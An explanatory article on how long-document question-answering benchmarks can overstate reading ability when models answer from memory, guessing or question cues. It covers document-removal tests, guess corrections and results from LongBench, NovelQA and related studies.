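# When language models answer long-document questions from memory instead of from the text

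## What does it mean to answer a long-document question without using the document?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and much of what that writing contains ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model can answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without looking anything up. In its teaching page *parametric memory and context*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. Researchers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters (another word for the weights), or memory for short.

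A model can also get an answer from its prompt, as when a user pastes in a contract, a novel or a program's source code and asks about it. The context window limits how much fits. It covers all the text the model can refer to while writing, including its own response, and Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Earlier generative models could take in about 8,000 tokens. Many of Google's Gemini models now take a million or more, which Google's *Long context* equates to eight English novels of average length, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives the same figure for a model released in September 2026. Models with windows this large are called long-context models.

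### Long-document tests and how they are scored

A model that can fit a novel in its prompt may still fail to find information in it, so researchers build tests. Each item in a long-document benchmark consists of a document, a question about it, and a reference answer that the graders treat as correct. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), one of the early collections, used this format for 21 datasets, with English documents averaging 6,711 words. The stories in its NarrativeQA portion were about 18,000 words long.

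Suppose the document is the full text of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, about 100,000 words, and the question is "What does Winston Smith buy when he goes back to the junk shop where he bought his diary?" The reference answer is "a glass paperweight".

If the model answers in its own words, the grader needs a rule for comparing the two strings. The usual rules come from *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has over 100,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer):

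F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "paperweight" scores zero on exact match. The answer's precision is 1 because its only word is in the reference answer, and its recall is 1/2 because the reference answer has two words. This gives an F1 of about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the benchmark uses the best match. It then averages the scores over all questions.

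Exact match and F1 are both crude measures. People answering SQuAD questions with the paragraph in front of them scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, losing points mostly because they included or left out an inessential phrase. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, given the SQuAD passage, scored 0.4% on exact match, while T5-base, a far smaller model trained on the task, scored 78.4%. GPT-3.5 probably found the answers but gave them in full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong.

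Multiple-choice items avoid this trouble because the score is the share of correct picks. That score must be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. For free-text answers, the chance level is close to zero. Random guessing on SQuAD earned 1.3% on exact match and 4.3% on F1.

A model can correctly answer a question about a long document without using the document. As Xia (2026) points out in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, a correct answer may come from parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training, and ordinary accuracy does not distinguish such an answer from one drawn from the text. A good score on any of these measures is therefore not enough to show that the model found the right passage, understood it and used it to answer, even though that is what the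 score is meant to show.

### Four routes to the paperweight

**Recall of the source text.** The model may have been trained on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and retained the scene in the shop. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorised. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as memorisation. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would still reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Nineteen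 Eighty-Four* almost entirely, and it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports thousands of near-verbatim words of the same Harry Potter book from every commercial model tested, including one unbroken stretch of 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model like that already has a copy of the novel in the prompt. But extraction experiments test only whether the model can recite a scene from its opening words, which is a different task from answering a question about the scene.

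**The model may recall the fact from elsewhere.** Study guides and student essays often discuss the paperweight as a symbol of the vanished past, so a model could have learned about it from them without reading any Orwell. The same can happen with any well-known subject. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) gives the example of a SQuAD passage on Super Bowl 50, the American football final. Without the passage, the model answered several of the questions correctly, though it included some wrong details.

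Shaier and colleagues divide question-answering datasets into those with questions about general facts and those with questions about the text itself ("What did the narrator mean by..."). They say a model without the text can answer the second kind only by chance. That seems right for an obscure exam passage, but it is wrong for a famous novel because the novel's events have become general knowledge.

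The wording of a question and its options can give away the answer. If the Orwell question were multiple choice, with the options "a loaf of bread", "a railway ticket", "a horse" and "a glass paperweight with a piece of coral inside", someone who had never heard of Orwell would get it right, because only the paperweight is the sort of thing a junk shop sells. It is also the longest and most specific option, as correct options often are when a test writer is careless. Researchers call such giveaways annotation artifacts.

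The classic demonstrations come from natural language inference, a task in which a model sees two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. Without seeing the premises, it picked the right one of the three labels 70% of the time on a standard dataset. Better wrong options ("a brass candlestick", "a china dog") would prevent this kind of guessing on the Orwell item, but they wouldn't prevent either kind of recall.

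A model can answer correctly by luck. Even if it guesses blindly, it will pick the paperweight about one time in four. Shaier and colleagues tested six models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with no supporting text, and the models scored between 22.7% and 32.3%. The researchers describe this as enough knowledge to answer about a third of the questions. But if a model knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, a score of 32.3% on four-option questions means that it knows about one in ten, and a model that knows nothing might score 22.7%. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that lucky guesses may have inflated the set of questions they count as known.

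In practice the routes mix. A model with a vague memory of the plot might strike out two options and guess between the others.

### Contamination and hallucination

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions, answers or source texts in a model's training data. It overlaps with the problem here, but either can occur without the other. A novel can be in the training data before anyone has written test questions about it. To avoid leakage in LongBench, Bai and colleagues took nearly all their borrowed items from the test portions of existing datasets, which models were less likely to have trained on. But the source documents could still be in the training data, and some models answered a fair number of the Wikipedia-based questions with no document at all. A model can also train on a text and retain little of it. Cooper and colleagues drew all 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection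 known to have gone into the training of several models, yet most of the models could not reproduce most of the books. And a model can use cues in a question's wording to answer without the document, even on a test that no model has seen.

Hallucination, the production of fluent but false or unsupported statements, is in one respect the opposite problem. A hallucinated answer is wrong, so a grader with the reference answer can catch it. An answer from memory to the Orwell question is right and has the wrong origin, and the grader has nothing to catch. The same habit can produce both, though. Give the model an edited copy of the novel in which Winston buys a brass candlestick, and a model that relies on memory will still answer "a glass paperweight", which is now an error. (Researchers call such a clash between document and memory a knowledge conflict.)

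### Where the concern came from

Similar worries predate long-context models. In 2018 the usual test of machine reading was a question about a short passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained existing systems on corrupted versions of five such datasets. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with a random one or with gibberish with the candidate answers scattered through it. In the passage-only version, they kept the passage and its answer but assigned the question at random.

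The Children's Book Test supplies 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a name, one system picked the right one from ten candidates 50.6% of the time without the story and 74.9% with it. When the missing word was a verb, another system did slightly better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On Who-did-What, a news dataset that leaves people's names in place, the score was 41.8% from the question alone and 67.0% with the passage. On the CNN news dataset, which replaces names with anonymous markers, the scores were 25.6% and 77.8%. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that systems did better from the question alone on Who-did-What because they had memorised facts about particular people.

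These older figures come from small systems that learned mainly from each dataset's own training questions, so they had little outside knowledge. Results on SQuAD show how much that has changed. In 2018 the dataset looked exceptionally well made, because the question-only system had an F1 of 4.0% and the full system 79.1%. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary three-billion-parameter Llama model, small by current standards, answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions with no passage. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the 2018 system could only select a span from a scrambled text, while the newer one could write any answer. But a counterpart of the same Llama model, trained on anonymised text to keep it from absorbing facts, answered only 1.9%. Both Llama models could benefit from cues and luck, so most of the 39.7% was probably recall.

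### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a model turns out to know the answers in advance, people tend to draw one of three conclusions, often without noticing which:

1. A model can answer the item without the document.
2. The model did answer from memory, although the document was in the prompt.
3. The score overstates how well the model reads.

A model that can answer without the document may still use it when it is there. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on their sentence pairs. They collected examples that a model could get right from partial input, then rewrote the part it had not needed so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the giveaways would keep the old label. Across 600 rewritten examples, the full-input model mostly switched to the new label, with 75% to 90% accuracy on seven of the eight kinds of edit. It scored 42% on the eighth, in which the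 edit made a previously undetermined hypothesis true. The researchers concluded that a strong partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring context, but not proof. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), however, covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on the full input do sometimes rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data. All these inputs were far shorter than a novel, so the results show more about what can be inferred from a partial-input score than about how models treat long documents.

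Answering from memory doesn't always inflate a model's score, since the model might have found the same answer by reading. Guessing can also inflate a score without any use of memory. A model that can find 40% of the answers in a text and guesses at the rest will score 55% on average on four-option questions.

Xia imagines two systems that both score 0.60 with the evidence supplied, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. We can treat these scores as results on 100 questions and assume that a system still gets right with the document whatever it gets right without it. The first system then got at least 50 of its 60 correct answers from the document, so it should score between 50 and 60 on an equally hard text it had never seen. For the second, we can be sure of only 10. It may be just as good at finding answers in a document, or it may be very poor at it, so its score on the unfamiliar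 text could be anything from 10 to 60.

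## How is the document-removal test run, and what can it miss?

The figures of 0.10 and 0.50 in Xia's example are no-document scores, which come from a document-removal test. The tester takes the document out of the prompt, asks the same questions again and counts how many the model still gets right. In full:

1. Give the model each question with its document, and grade the answers. This gives the full-document score.
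2. Delete the document from the prompt, along with any instruction that makes no sense without it.
3. Put the same questions, with the same options, to the same model at the same settings.
4. Grade the new answers by the same rule. This gives the no-document score.
5. Compare it with the full-document score and with the chance level.

*MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-context benchmark, includes a test of this kind on its single-document questions. Average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 without the documents. The model still gave 2030 as the date for the world's malaria targets and the correct designation of a famous UN document. But when asked how many obstacles a document described, it answered "many" instead of "two".

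Using the same model in both runs avoids a weakness of the older tests, which trained a separate system on the stripped input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* points out that such a system can reveal giveaways in a dataset, but it is a different model from the one that gets the full input. However, the full-input model may behave oddly when given a kind of input it never saw in training. This is probably a small worry for chat models, which routinely answer questions without documents.

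### Whether the model may decline

The prompt's instructions about guessing can change the result completely. In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which web publishers serve passages directly to AI models. To find out how much of the system's accuracy came from the passages, they drew 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: KILT-HotpotQA (questions that combine two Wikipedia pages), BrowseComp+ (obscure puzzles about web pages) and LOONG (questions about company filings). They withheld the passages from OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and tried two prompts. The first was the system's normal prompt with the passages left blank. It told the model to use only the supplied context and to reply "Not enough context" if the information was missing. The second told the model to answer from its own knowledge.

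| Questions | Normal prompt with passages | Normal prompt, no passages | Own-knowledge prompt, no passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| BrowseComp+ | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOONG, single figures | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOONG, comparisons | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

On the Wikipedia questions, gpt-5-mini could give two thirds of the answers, but a test with only the normal prompt would suggest that it knew none. The zeros in the middle column show that the model followed its instructions. Even 0.67 may be too low. Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper bound and describe the prompt that produced it as an instruction to always guess. But that prompt also tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it does not know the answer, and a model that is only half sure might do so.

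*GACC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models compress long texts, has a no-document prompt that doesn't offer the option of declining to answer, and its grading rules count a non-answer as wrong. The rules also disallow extra claims that the source does not support, so a model that answers correctly from memory but adds a true detail from elsewhere could be marked wrong.

Allowing abstention also distorts comparisons between models, because some decline to answer far more often than others. *CLADE* (2026), a study of questions about drugs and diseases, offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". On one set of 160 questions with no page provided, OLMo 2 7B got 37.5% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 25.0%, but OLMo declined 11.2% of the questions and Qwen declined 59.4%. If each model had guessed at random among the five diseases instead of declining, the expected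 scores would be 39.7% and 36.9%, so most of the gap arose because OLMo answered more of the questions.

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 503 four-option questions about long documents, makes the same kind of adjustment. Alongside the raw scores, it reports scores that give each response without a valid choice a 25% chance of being right.

### Whether the question identifies its source

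A question written for someone who has the document may make no sense without it. For example, nobody could answer "What does he buy when he goes back to the shop?" without knowing that the question is about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The tester can add the title and author, which seems fair if the full-document prompt includes them too. Leaving them out will tend to lower the no-document score even if the model remembers the answer.

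Many of the LOONG comparison questions had this problem because they referred only to "the documents above". Chen and colleagues rewrote them to list the companies, but added the financial year only when testing a separate web-search system. With the filings removed, a question about a company's earnings may therefore not have specified the year. That could partly explain why gpt-5-mini scored zero on questions asking for a single figure, though the companies are obscure and the model probably couldn't have given the right figures even with the year.

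### Samples, panels and reasoning

A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single run may miss an answer the model can give from memory. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question and estimated how often at least one was right. Each model could be run with or without reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. All the questions were factual and came without documents, and most needed no working out. Reasoning still helped every model. With many answers sampled per question, it nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B could answer on one of the two datasets.

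Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's single-answer accuracy was then 26.2% on one dataset and 55.4% on the other, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. Changing only the prompt had a smaller effect in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two datasets. A tester who leaves reasoning on for the full-document run and turns it off for the no-document run will therefore overstate the document's contribution.

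*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers three ways in which reasoning might raise such scores. The model may try a wider range of answers and hit the right one by luck, work out the answer from other facts, or reach a stored fact that it could not produce directly. In each case the model did without the document, so the difference hardly matters for checking a benchmark, though it matters a good deal for finding out what the model has memorised. Repeated sampling does not settle what the model has memorised either. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model knew an answer perfectly, by the study's internal measure, but was highly unlikely to produce it even once.

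Counting any correct sample as a success is risky on multiple-choice questions, because a model can succeed by guessing. With four options and n independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 58% for three guesses and 94% for ten. The same problem arises if a benchmark's builders drop every question that at least one of three models answers correctly without the document. If the models know nothing and guess independently, the builders will drop 58% of good questions. If they drop only the questions that all three models get right, they will lose under 2% to luck, but they will keep questions that one or two of the models know. Bai and colleagues rejected any question that all three models in their panel answered correctly, but those models had the documents, so the panel screened for easy questions and not specifically for remembered ones.

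### Correcting for guesses

For a single run there is a standard correction. Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with chance c of being right. Its no-document score is then

score = k + (1 − k)c

which rearranges to

k = (score − c) / (1 − c)

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 33.1% of the LongBench v2 questions correctly without the documents. Each question has four options, so k = (0.331 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.11. On the single-document questions it scored 40.0%, which gives k = 0.20. *CLADE* applies the formula to a small model that picked the right disease out of five options 25.1% of the time, and concludes that the model could recall about 6% of the facts.

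These estimates are less precise than they look because dividing by 0.75 increases their sampling error by a third. With 503 questions, the 95% interval around the 0.11 estimate runs from about 0.05 to 0.16. For the 175 single-document questions, the interval is about 0.10 to 0.30.

The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly is a bigger problem. A model that knows none of the answers, but can rule out one obviously wrong option on every question, will score 33.3%. The formula gives k = 0.11 for that score, almost exactly GPT-4o's result. So GPT-4o may have known about a ninth of the answers, or it may have known none and been good at ruling out wrong options. The uncorrected 33.1% is more useful for deciding whether the benchmark needs its documents.

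Sometimes the assumption clearly fails. On LongBench v2's 33 questions about tables and other structured data, GLM-4-Plus scored 6.1% without the data, which gives k = −0.25. It answered two of the 33 correctly, and random guessing would do that badly only about once in 200 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B got the same score. Most likely, the models often declined to choose, though the wrong options may also have looked more plausible than the right ones without the data. The tester can check whether the models declined by counting the responses that contain no valid choice. If the wrong options did look more plausible, the true c is below 25% and the formula understates k.

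The chance of guessing correctly, c, is usually close to zero for free-text answers, but it is higher when the question lists the candidates. LOONG's comparison questions ask which of several named companies had the highest value on some measure, so the number of possible answers is just the number of companies. Chen and colleagues found 17 comparisons that the model got right without having all the evidence. In five of them, the winning company appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. They attributed these correct answers to luck or to reasoning from the few companies that were in the text, because the model had shown almost no memory of the figures.

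### Removing only part of the document

In *SCIDQA*, Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024) varied how much of a paper the model was given. They collected 2,937 questions that peer reviewers had asked about machine-learning papers, with answers from the papers' authors. GPT-4o scored 48.5 from the question alone, 50.6 with the paper's title and abstract, 46.6 with three retrieved excerpts and 54.0 with the full text.

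Each score averages several measures of similarity to the reference answer with marks from three language models for relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. A relevant, well-written wrong answer can therefore earn many of the points, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model already knew nearly everything in the papers. Nobody knows what a fluent answer written without knowledge of the paper would score on this scale, so the formula has no value for c.

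Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have used what it remembered of the papers. The two-point gain from the title and abstract would fit that, but an abstract also contains information that can help answer a question. A run with the title alone would have separated the two effects.

Some of the smaller models' averages also look unreliable. Falcon 7B's average rises from 28.5 with the question alone to 42.3 with the full text of the papers, but this gain may come from a data error. Two of the scores behind the 28.5 are 0.4 and 0.5, where other models have values around 40 and 50, so someone may have mixed fractions with percentages. Counting only the grades given by language models, Falcon scored 51.8 in both conditions.

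An evidence-only test removes everything except the passages that contain the answer. The model can still use its memory, but it no longer has to search. A model that does well on the passages and badly on the whole document is probably failing to find the evidence or being distracted by the surrounding text. On the LOONG comparisons, gpt-5-mini scored 0.47 with the complete filings and 0.63 with retrieved passages, even though the retrieval often missed some of the evidence. To allow direct comparison, Xia's protocol tests a model on the same questions with no evidence, the full context, retrieved passages and the isolated evidence.

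The tester can also keep the document and delete only the evidence. *CLADE* includes two such edits on 130 drug questions whose page named the answer. One deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The other replaced the disease's name with a broader category, so that "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". Neither version contained the answer, but the category hint encouraged the models to guess. Across three models, abstentions were 17.4 points lower with the category left in than with the sentences deleted, and wrong answers were 5.1 points higher. OLMo correctly named a disease for the drug lovastatin with no page, then switched to a similar disease after reading a page that mentioned only hyperlipidemia. A score on a partly stripped document therefore reflects both memory and guesses prompted by the remaining text.

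### The truncation ceiling

Part of a document is also removed whenever it is too long for the model's context window. Testers often cut out the middle and join the two ends. In *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) use this truncation to check whether scores are plausible. If the window has length L_m, the document has length L_d and the key passage is equally likely to be anywhere, the model will see that passage only about L_m/L_d of the time. A model that can neither remember nor guess the answer should not score much above that fraction.

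Yuan and colleagues applied the check to ChatGLM3-6B, which has a 32,000-token window, on Chinese documents of 256,000 characters. The model scored 26.43%, above the ceiling of 12.5%. They had already replaced names and other keywords to block recall, and the questions were not multiple-choice, so they attributed the high score to the scoring method. The ordinary F1 score gives credit for shared words even when those words carry no information. Under a stricter rule, which required the answer's keywords and ignored filler words, the score dropped to 8.38%.

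Yuan and colleagues' explanation is convincing for most of the excess, but the ceiling is generous because it assumes perfect reading. The model scored 51.21% under the strict rule on 16,000-character documents, which fit in the window, so it should score about an eighth of that, or 6.4%, on the longest documents. The small remainder above 6.4% could be partial credit, a little memory or a mismatch of units, since the ratio divides tokens by characters. A score below the ceiling does not rule out recall, because the stricter rule would also have reduced the score of a model that was recalling answers.

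### Why answerability does not prove reliance

The removal test shows which questions a model can answer without the document, but not whether the model relied on memory when it had the document. Srikanth and Rudinger showed this difference with sentence pairs, and results on KILT-HotpotQA also illustrate it. On that dataset, gpt-5-mini could answer 67 of the 100 questions from memory, and it answered 86 correctly when it had retrieved passages. For 52 of those 86, the passages included all the evidence. For another 26, some evidence was missing but the answer was in the text. The answer was absent from the passages in only eight cases. Memory could therefore have supplied up to 67 of the answers, but it clearly supplied only eight. For the other 78 correct answers, the model may have read the answer, remembered it, or remembered it and confirmed it in the passages.

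Those eight cases also show how a removal test can miss reliance on memory. The normal prompt forbade outside knowledge, and the model scored 0.00 under it when given no passages. When given some related text, the model stopped declining to answer and used memory to fill in what the text lacked. For example, one question asked which prize a British singer's debut album had won. The retrieved text contained none of the four pieces of evidence, but the model correctly answered the Mercury Prize.

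Related text may also help a model recall facts it could not otherwise produce. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the remaining short list into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The list alone recovered most of the gain from reasoning. The model had written those facts itself, so this is only indirect evidence about documents, but a long text on the same subject would contain many similar facts. A model that cannot say what Winston Smith buys when asked without the novel might remember after reading the rest of it, even with the shop scene removed. Deleting only the evidence, as *CLADE* does, would catch this kind of recall, but deleting the whole document would miss it.

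A model that scores low without the document may still use shortcuts that don't involve memory. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from sentence pairs. In the training data, the claim that a boy is crying was false when the other sentence mentioned a camera, presumably because children smile for photographs. A model could learn to rely on the mention of a camera without understanding either sentence, and a test that removed the sentence with the camera would not detect this shortcut.

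Long documents can allow similar shortcuts. One KILT-HotpotQA question asks which film stars Rose McGowan and features the character of Earl McGraw's daughter. The question is meant to require several connected facts, but gpt-5-mini correctly answered *Planet Terror* with only one of the three pieces of evidence, because the title was in the text it had. A model could reach that answer by matching a name in the question to a nearby film title. This shortcut works only when the text is present.

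## How many benchmark questions can models answer with no document?

Without the document, models can answer anywhere from almost none to well over half of a benchmark's questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 60.94% of the four-option questions in a benchmark of English fiction without seeing the novels. GPT-4o, a later model, correctly answered 25.6% of LongBench v2's four-option questions on groups of documents without seeing them, about the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this difference is probably due to how well known the documents are, but the form of the questions and the scoring rule also matter.

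### Wikipedia questions

The LongBench figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Bai and colleagues gave three models the questions from eight of its datasets without the documents. The scores below are F1, for which the chance level is close to zero. DuReader instead uses ROUGE-L, a related measure that also considers word order. Each cell gives the no-document score first, then the full-document score.

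| Dataset | Source | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Books and films | 4.7 → 23.6 | 7.9 → 18.7 | 8.9 → 21.1 |
| Qasper | Research papers | 12.4 → 43.3 | 12.5 → 19.2 | 14.2 → 31.5 |
| MultiFieldQA (English) | Mixed | 15.7 → 52.3 | 16.4 → 36.8 | 12.5 → 46.2 |
| MultiFieldQA (Chinese) | Mixed | 10.9 → 61.2 | 5.1 → 11.9 | 20.4 → 51.6 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 31.7 → 51.6 | 25.5 → 25.4 | 17.0 → 45.1 |
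| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia | 28.9 → 37.7 | 28.2 → 32.8 | 19.9 → 34.0 |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 15.0 → 26.9 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 7.7 → 21.9 |
| DuReader | Chinese web search | 17.1 → 28.7 | 2.6 → 5.2 | 16.9 → 37.6 |

GPT-3.5's no-document score was 61% of its full-document score on HotpotQA and 77% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the questions being based on Wikipedia, a common source of training data. Chen and colleagues similarly found that memory alone could account for most of their system's correct answers on the KILT questions, which are also based on Wikipedia.

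Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation, because MuSiQue also draws on it and GPT-3.5 scored only 15.0 there. The number of facts a question chains together doesn't fully explain the scores either. A model that lacks any one of those facts will usually fail, but MuSiQue's questions chain together up to four facts and 2WikiMultihopQA's up to five.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. On Qasper, which asks questions about language-processing papers, three quite different models scored between 12.4 and 14.2 without the paper. If they were answering from memory, their scores would probably differ more, as they do on HotpotQA. More likely, they made plausible guesses that shared a few words with the reference answers. GPT-3.5's score of 4.7 on NarrativeQA doesn't prove that it knew nothing of the stories, because the questions may not have named them.

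Llama 2 did slightly better on HotpotQA and MuSiQue without the documents than with them. It could take in only about 4,000 tokens, while HotpotQA's documents averaged 9,151 words. Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of the documents to make them fit, so much of the evidence never reached the model.

They also suggest measuring how well a model understands long text by subtracting its no-document score from its full-document score. By that measure, ChatGLM2-6B beats GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, with a gain of 28.1 points compared with 19.9. But subtraction exaggerates the gap because GPT-3.5 had less room to improve. ChatGLM2-6B gained 34% of the points still available to it, and GPT-3.5 gained 29%.

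### Famous novels

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels that average more than 200,000 tokens. Literature students wrote most of the questions, choosing novels they already knew. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options, where chance is 25%, and a free-answer version, which GPT-4 graded. The table again gives the score without the novel, then the score with it.

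| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.94 → 71.80 | 34.30 → 46.88 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.77 → 66.84 | 22.36 → 46.04 |
| InternLM2 20B | 33.05 → 49.18 | 15.51 → 32.37 |
| InternLM2 7B | 33.58 → 43.51 | 14.12 → 30.90 |

Giving GPT-4 the novel raised its score by only about 11 points on multiple-choice questions and 13 on free-answer questions. People who had read the books scored 97% on multiple-choice and 90% on free-answer in a sample of 100 questions, so GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve further.

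The set-up made recall easier in two ways. The prompt named the book, which LongBench's bare questions often did not, and it listed all the questions about that book together, about 26 on average. Such a list mentions many of the characters and events, so one question can give away part of the answer to another. The choice of questions, however, made recall harder. Before writing question templates, Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in what GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 remembered of novels, then aimed the templates at minor details and events spread over several chapters.

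GPT-4's scores with the novel are also lower than they might have been, because it did not always get the whole book. Its window held 128,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues cut off the end of anything longer. When the evidence was in the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 83.17% on multiple choice and 53.64% on free answers. When the evidence came later, it scored 59.22% and 32.01%, slightly below its no-document scores on the full set of questions. The late questions come only from longer novels and may be harder, so these scores are not directly comparable with the others. Still, they suggest that having the text helped GPT-4 little with questions about the later parts of long novels.

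One of GPT-4's errors may have been caused by the cut. Asked who Percy Grimm is in William Faulkner's *Light in August*, GPT-4 replied that he does not appear in the novel. Wang and colleagues class this as overlooking a detail, but Grimm enters only near the end of the book, possibly in the part they had removed. If so, GPT-4 was right about the text in its prompt and would have done better to answer from memory.

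Multiple choice raises the no-document score by more than lucky guesses can explain. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4's multiple-choice score from 60.94% to about 48%, still well above its 34.30% on free answers. A model that can't produce a name may recognise it in a list or rule out the alternatives. GPT-4 may have had a further advantage because it wrote the wrong options itself, and Wang and colleagues rewrote only those too close to the right answer. Claude 2.1 shows a similar gap, with 36% after correction and 22% on free answers. The two InternLM2 models score about 11% after correction, below their free-answer scores, so the options seem to have helped only the stronger models.

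### How much of a book a model can hold

A model's no-document score on a novel reflects both its memory of the text and its memory of what other people have written about it. The extraction experiments by Cooper and colleagues measure only memory of the text. For each book, they calculated coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised 50-token passage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96% with their usual threshold of 0.1% for counting a passage as memorised, and still 43% with a threshold of 50%.

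Coverage was under 2% for most of the 200 books. Cooper and colleagues chose half of the books at random and picked the other half by hand to include popular books, obscure ones and books by writers who were suing Meta. No model's coverage reached 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of those writers. Across random passages from the whole Books3 collection, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6%, but that average would badly mislead anyone building a test on classic novels.

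Models of similar size differ greatly on the same book, so fame alone does not determine coverage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49%, compared with 6% for Qwen2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek 67B. Among Meta's models, newer versions have usually memorized more than older ones of the same size. With the threshold at 1%, coverage of the Harry Potter book was 25% for Llama 1 65B and 91% for Llama 3.1 70B. Meta trained both on Books3, so the difference must come from how it trained them or from other training data, such as extra copies and quotations.

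Some of the text that models seem to remember from a book comes from quotations. The seven largest models, from four developers, had memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Cooper and colleagues found that both passages contain famous lines that many websites repeat.

The results for *Beloved* also suggest that no-document scores can be too low. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens at a time, its coverage of the novel was about 12.5%, but with 800 tokens it was nearly 80%. A question alone is a much weaker cue than an 800-token passage from the novel.

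### Mixed documents and small samples

LongBench v2 covers a wider range of material, and its question writers supplied documents they had read or used themselves. In 2024, Bai and colleagues ran five models on it with and without the documents. Random guessing would score 25% throughout.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Plus | Qwen2.5 72B | GLM-4 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
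| Single document | 175 | 40.0 → 48.6 | 33.7 → 41.7 | 33.7 → 40.6 | 30.9 → 30.9 | 31.4 → 34.9 |
| Several documents | 125 | 25.6 → 44.0 | 27.2 → 42.4 | 31.2 → 35.2 | 21.6 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Learning from the prompt | 81 | 32.1 → 58.0 | 25.9 → 46.9 | 25.9 → 42.0 | 18.5 → 33.3 | 24.7 → 23.5 |
| Dialogue history | 39 | 38.5 → 46.2 | 10.3 → 51.3 | 28.2 → 25.6 | 30.8 → 38.5 | 23.1 → 17.9 |
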